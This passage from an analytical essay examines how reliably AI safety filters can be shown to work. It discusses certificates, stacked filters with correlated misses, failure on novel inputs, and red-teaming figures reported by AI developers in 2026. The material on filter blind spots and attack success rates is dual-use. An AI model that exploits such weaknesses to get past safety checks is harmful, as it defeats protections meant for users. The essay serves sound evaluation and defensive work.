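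Text raises a further difficulty because a small edit can change the right answer. Replacing "sunflower" with "almond" can make a safe recipe dangerous for someone with a nut allergy. If the filter approves the sunflower version and a certificate guarantees the same verdict after any single edit, the filter will also approve the almond version. Certificates make more sense for inputs that the filter rejects, because if an edit makes one of those inputs safe, the worst result is a false positive.

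### Stacking several checks

A developer can add a second filter instead of perfecting the first. Suppose each filter misses one output in 10,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss one output in 100 million. If the second filter misses 1% of the outputs that the first one misses, both miss one output in a million, which is 100 times as many.

Even if two filters share no weakness, the higher figure is the natural starting point. The recipe filter misses one exchange in 10,000 because 1% of recipes are bad and it misses 1% of those. A second filter with the same rates, whose mistakes on bad recipes were independent of the first filter's, would miss 1% of the bad recipes that got past the first, so both would miss one exchange in a million. Multiplying the two per-exchange rates gives one in 100 million, which is too low because it counts the rarity of bad recipes twice.

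Real filters will probably do worse, since some bad outputs are hard for any filter to recognise. Let $d(x)$ be the chance that a newly trained filter misses output $x$, and let $p$ be its average over all outputs. If two teams train filters separately, the chance that both miss a random output is

$$E[d(x)^2]=p^2+\mathrm{Var}(d(x))$$

Any variation in difficulty therefore pushes the joint rate above $p^2$, even if the teams never share data or methods.

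Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on ordinary software. In Butler and Finelli's account of the experiment, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and several failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and other researchers later confirmed their conclusion.

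*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a rough comparison for language-model judges. On average, four judges did little better than chance at checking another judge's positive verdicts. The study wasn't designed to measure shared errors, and those judges were looking for successful attacks rather than filtering outputs. But if a second judge repeated about half of the first one's mistakes, adding it would only about halve the error rate.

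Proving that its two filters are independent would take the company as many exchanges as testing the pair directly. To support a joint rate of one in 100 million, it would have to show that the second filter misses at most one in 10,000 of the outputs that the first one misses. By the rule of three, that takes 30,000 of the first filter's misses, all caught by the second. Collecting that many misses would take 300 million exchanges.

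Butler and Finelli make the general version of this argument for three programs that vote. If each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing per hour, assuming the programs fail independently. Without that assumption, the chance could be as high as about 1%. They conclude that experiments can expose dependence at moderate failure rates but can never establish independence at ultra-low ones.

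A second filter is still worth having if it takes few resources, because even a tenfold reduction in misses is valuable. But it also adds false positives. If each filter wrongly rejects 2% of good recipes, the pair could reject up to 4%.

### Certificates or lower bounds

Every route to a very low failure rate relies on an assumption that the observed failures can't confirm.

| Route | Assumption that adds the confidence | How it could fail |
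|---|---|---|
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The filter probably met its goal before the test | Earlier filters were never tested to that level |
| Smoothing and bound propagation | Inputs stay inside the certified region | Someone writes a new text |
| Stacked checks | The filters share few misses | Some bad outputs are hard for all of them |
| Tail forecasts | The tail keeps its shape | A new kind of query appears |
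| Estimates from internals | The network's structure explains how its failures arise | The cause is in the inputs, outside the network |

Butler and Finelli took the pessimistic position that engineers would have to either accept reliability requirements that tests can verify or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. On this view, red-teaming and random sampling can put a lower bound on a filter's risk and rule out high failure rates, but they can't show that the risk is as low as one in a billion.

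The Alignment Research Center is more hopeful, because it wants to derive independence from a network's structure, as in its example of three one-in-a-million conditions that must all hold. One of Butler and Finelli's objections was that there is little hope of deriving the rate of shared errors from basic laws, because programming errors arise in people's minds. The Center's approach answers this surprisingly well, since a trained network's errors arise from weights that its developer can read. Butler and Finelli also allowed for a new mathematical formulation that would need only moderate testing, and the Center's programme attempts something similar.

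The weights still don't determine what people will type or which outputs are bad. A proof about a filter must model both, and errors in that modelling could easily exceed one in a billion. Kezins and colleagues see their method as a route towards certifiable AI safety, but it can't certify safety against categories of harm missing from their examples.

For now, the pessimists have the better case about deployed filters, because no certificate described here bounds how often a full-size filter misses bad outputs in unrestricted text. Their argument is weaker as a prediction about future certificates, because it concerns what black-box tests can establish, and the Center's methods would examine the filter's internals.

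### How to word a claim

A claim should contain enough detail for another team to repeat the measurement and to recognise when it no longer applies. The recipe company could write:

A miss occurs when the filter approves a recipe containing nuts after the user has mentioned a nut allergy. In a random sample of 100,000 exchanges from September, version 2 of the filter had 9 misses (95% interval: 4 to 17). Graders recognised 45 of 50 known misses mixed into a separate sample, so the real rate is probably nearer 10 per 100,000. An automated attack with access only to the filter's verdicts succeeded on 76 of 200 goals, with up to 50 attempts at each (95% interval: 31% to 45%). Paid testers with the same access found 6 failures in 60 hours, an average of one every 10 hours (95% interval: 5 to 27). The company has not tested more capable attackers and does not extrapolate to lower rates. These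 figures are valid for six months, or less if the company changes the filter, the threshold or the language model, or if bad recipes exceed 1.5% of those generated.

A buyer could use this claim, though it is less impressive than "99.99% safe". The description of the sample matters because performance can fall sharply on unfamiliar inputs. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the filter model Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of public benchmark prompts but only 33.8% of new ones. Reporting only its overall accuracy of 85.3% would hide this gap.

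The counts should separate misses from false positives. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned action or overrides it, which is close to a filter's job. In their example, the monitor makes 4 errors in 50,000 decisions, 2 of each kind. They show that recording only the total number of errors can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. They assume the labels are correct, so anyone using their model would still have to account for grader error separately.

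A claim that goes beyond the observed failure rate should include the assumption that supports it. For example, a company that announces a miss rate of one in a million after 830,000 trials without a miss should also say that it started with 90% confidence in a rate of one in 10 million, and explain why it had that confidence.

Expiry conditions matter because old evidence loses much of its value after a change. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in a new one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then gets an update. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the car needs another 19 million miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the car needs 170 million, more than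 it drove before the update, because the doubt about the update outweighs the old record. A developer that retrains a filter every month would therefore need either strong evidence that retraining never makes the filter worse or a new test each time.

### What developers claimed in 2026

Anthropic's figures for its final filter meet several of these requirements. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability, describe the attackers and their rewards, and report both hours and queries. The single find in 198,000 queries is the result that most needs an interval. OpenAI's 700,000 hours of automated searching on GPT-5.6 is only an attack budget, but OpenAI clearly states the limits of the evidence from Astra's zero observed attacks.

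None of these figures is a residual failure rate, and none comes close to supporting a claim of one failure in a billion. Kezins and colleagues say the safety claims for filters such as Anthropic's rest entirely on red-teaming, which can only show that the attacks people tried failed. Even those results can go out of date quickly, as the UK AI Security Institute's six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI updated the safeguards.
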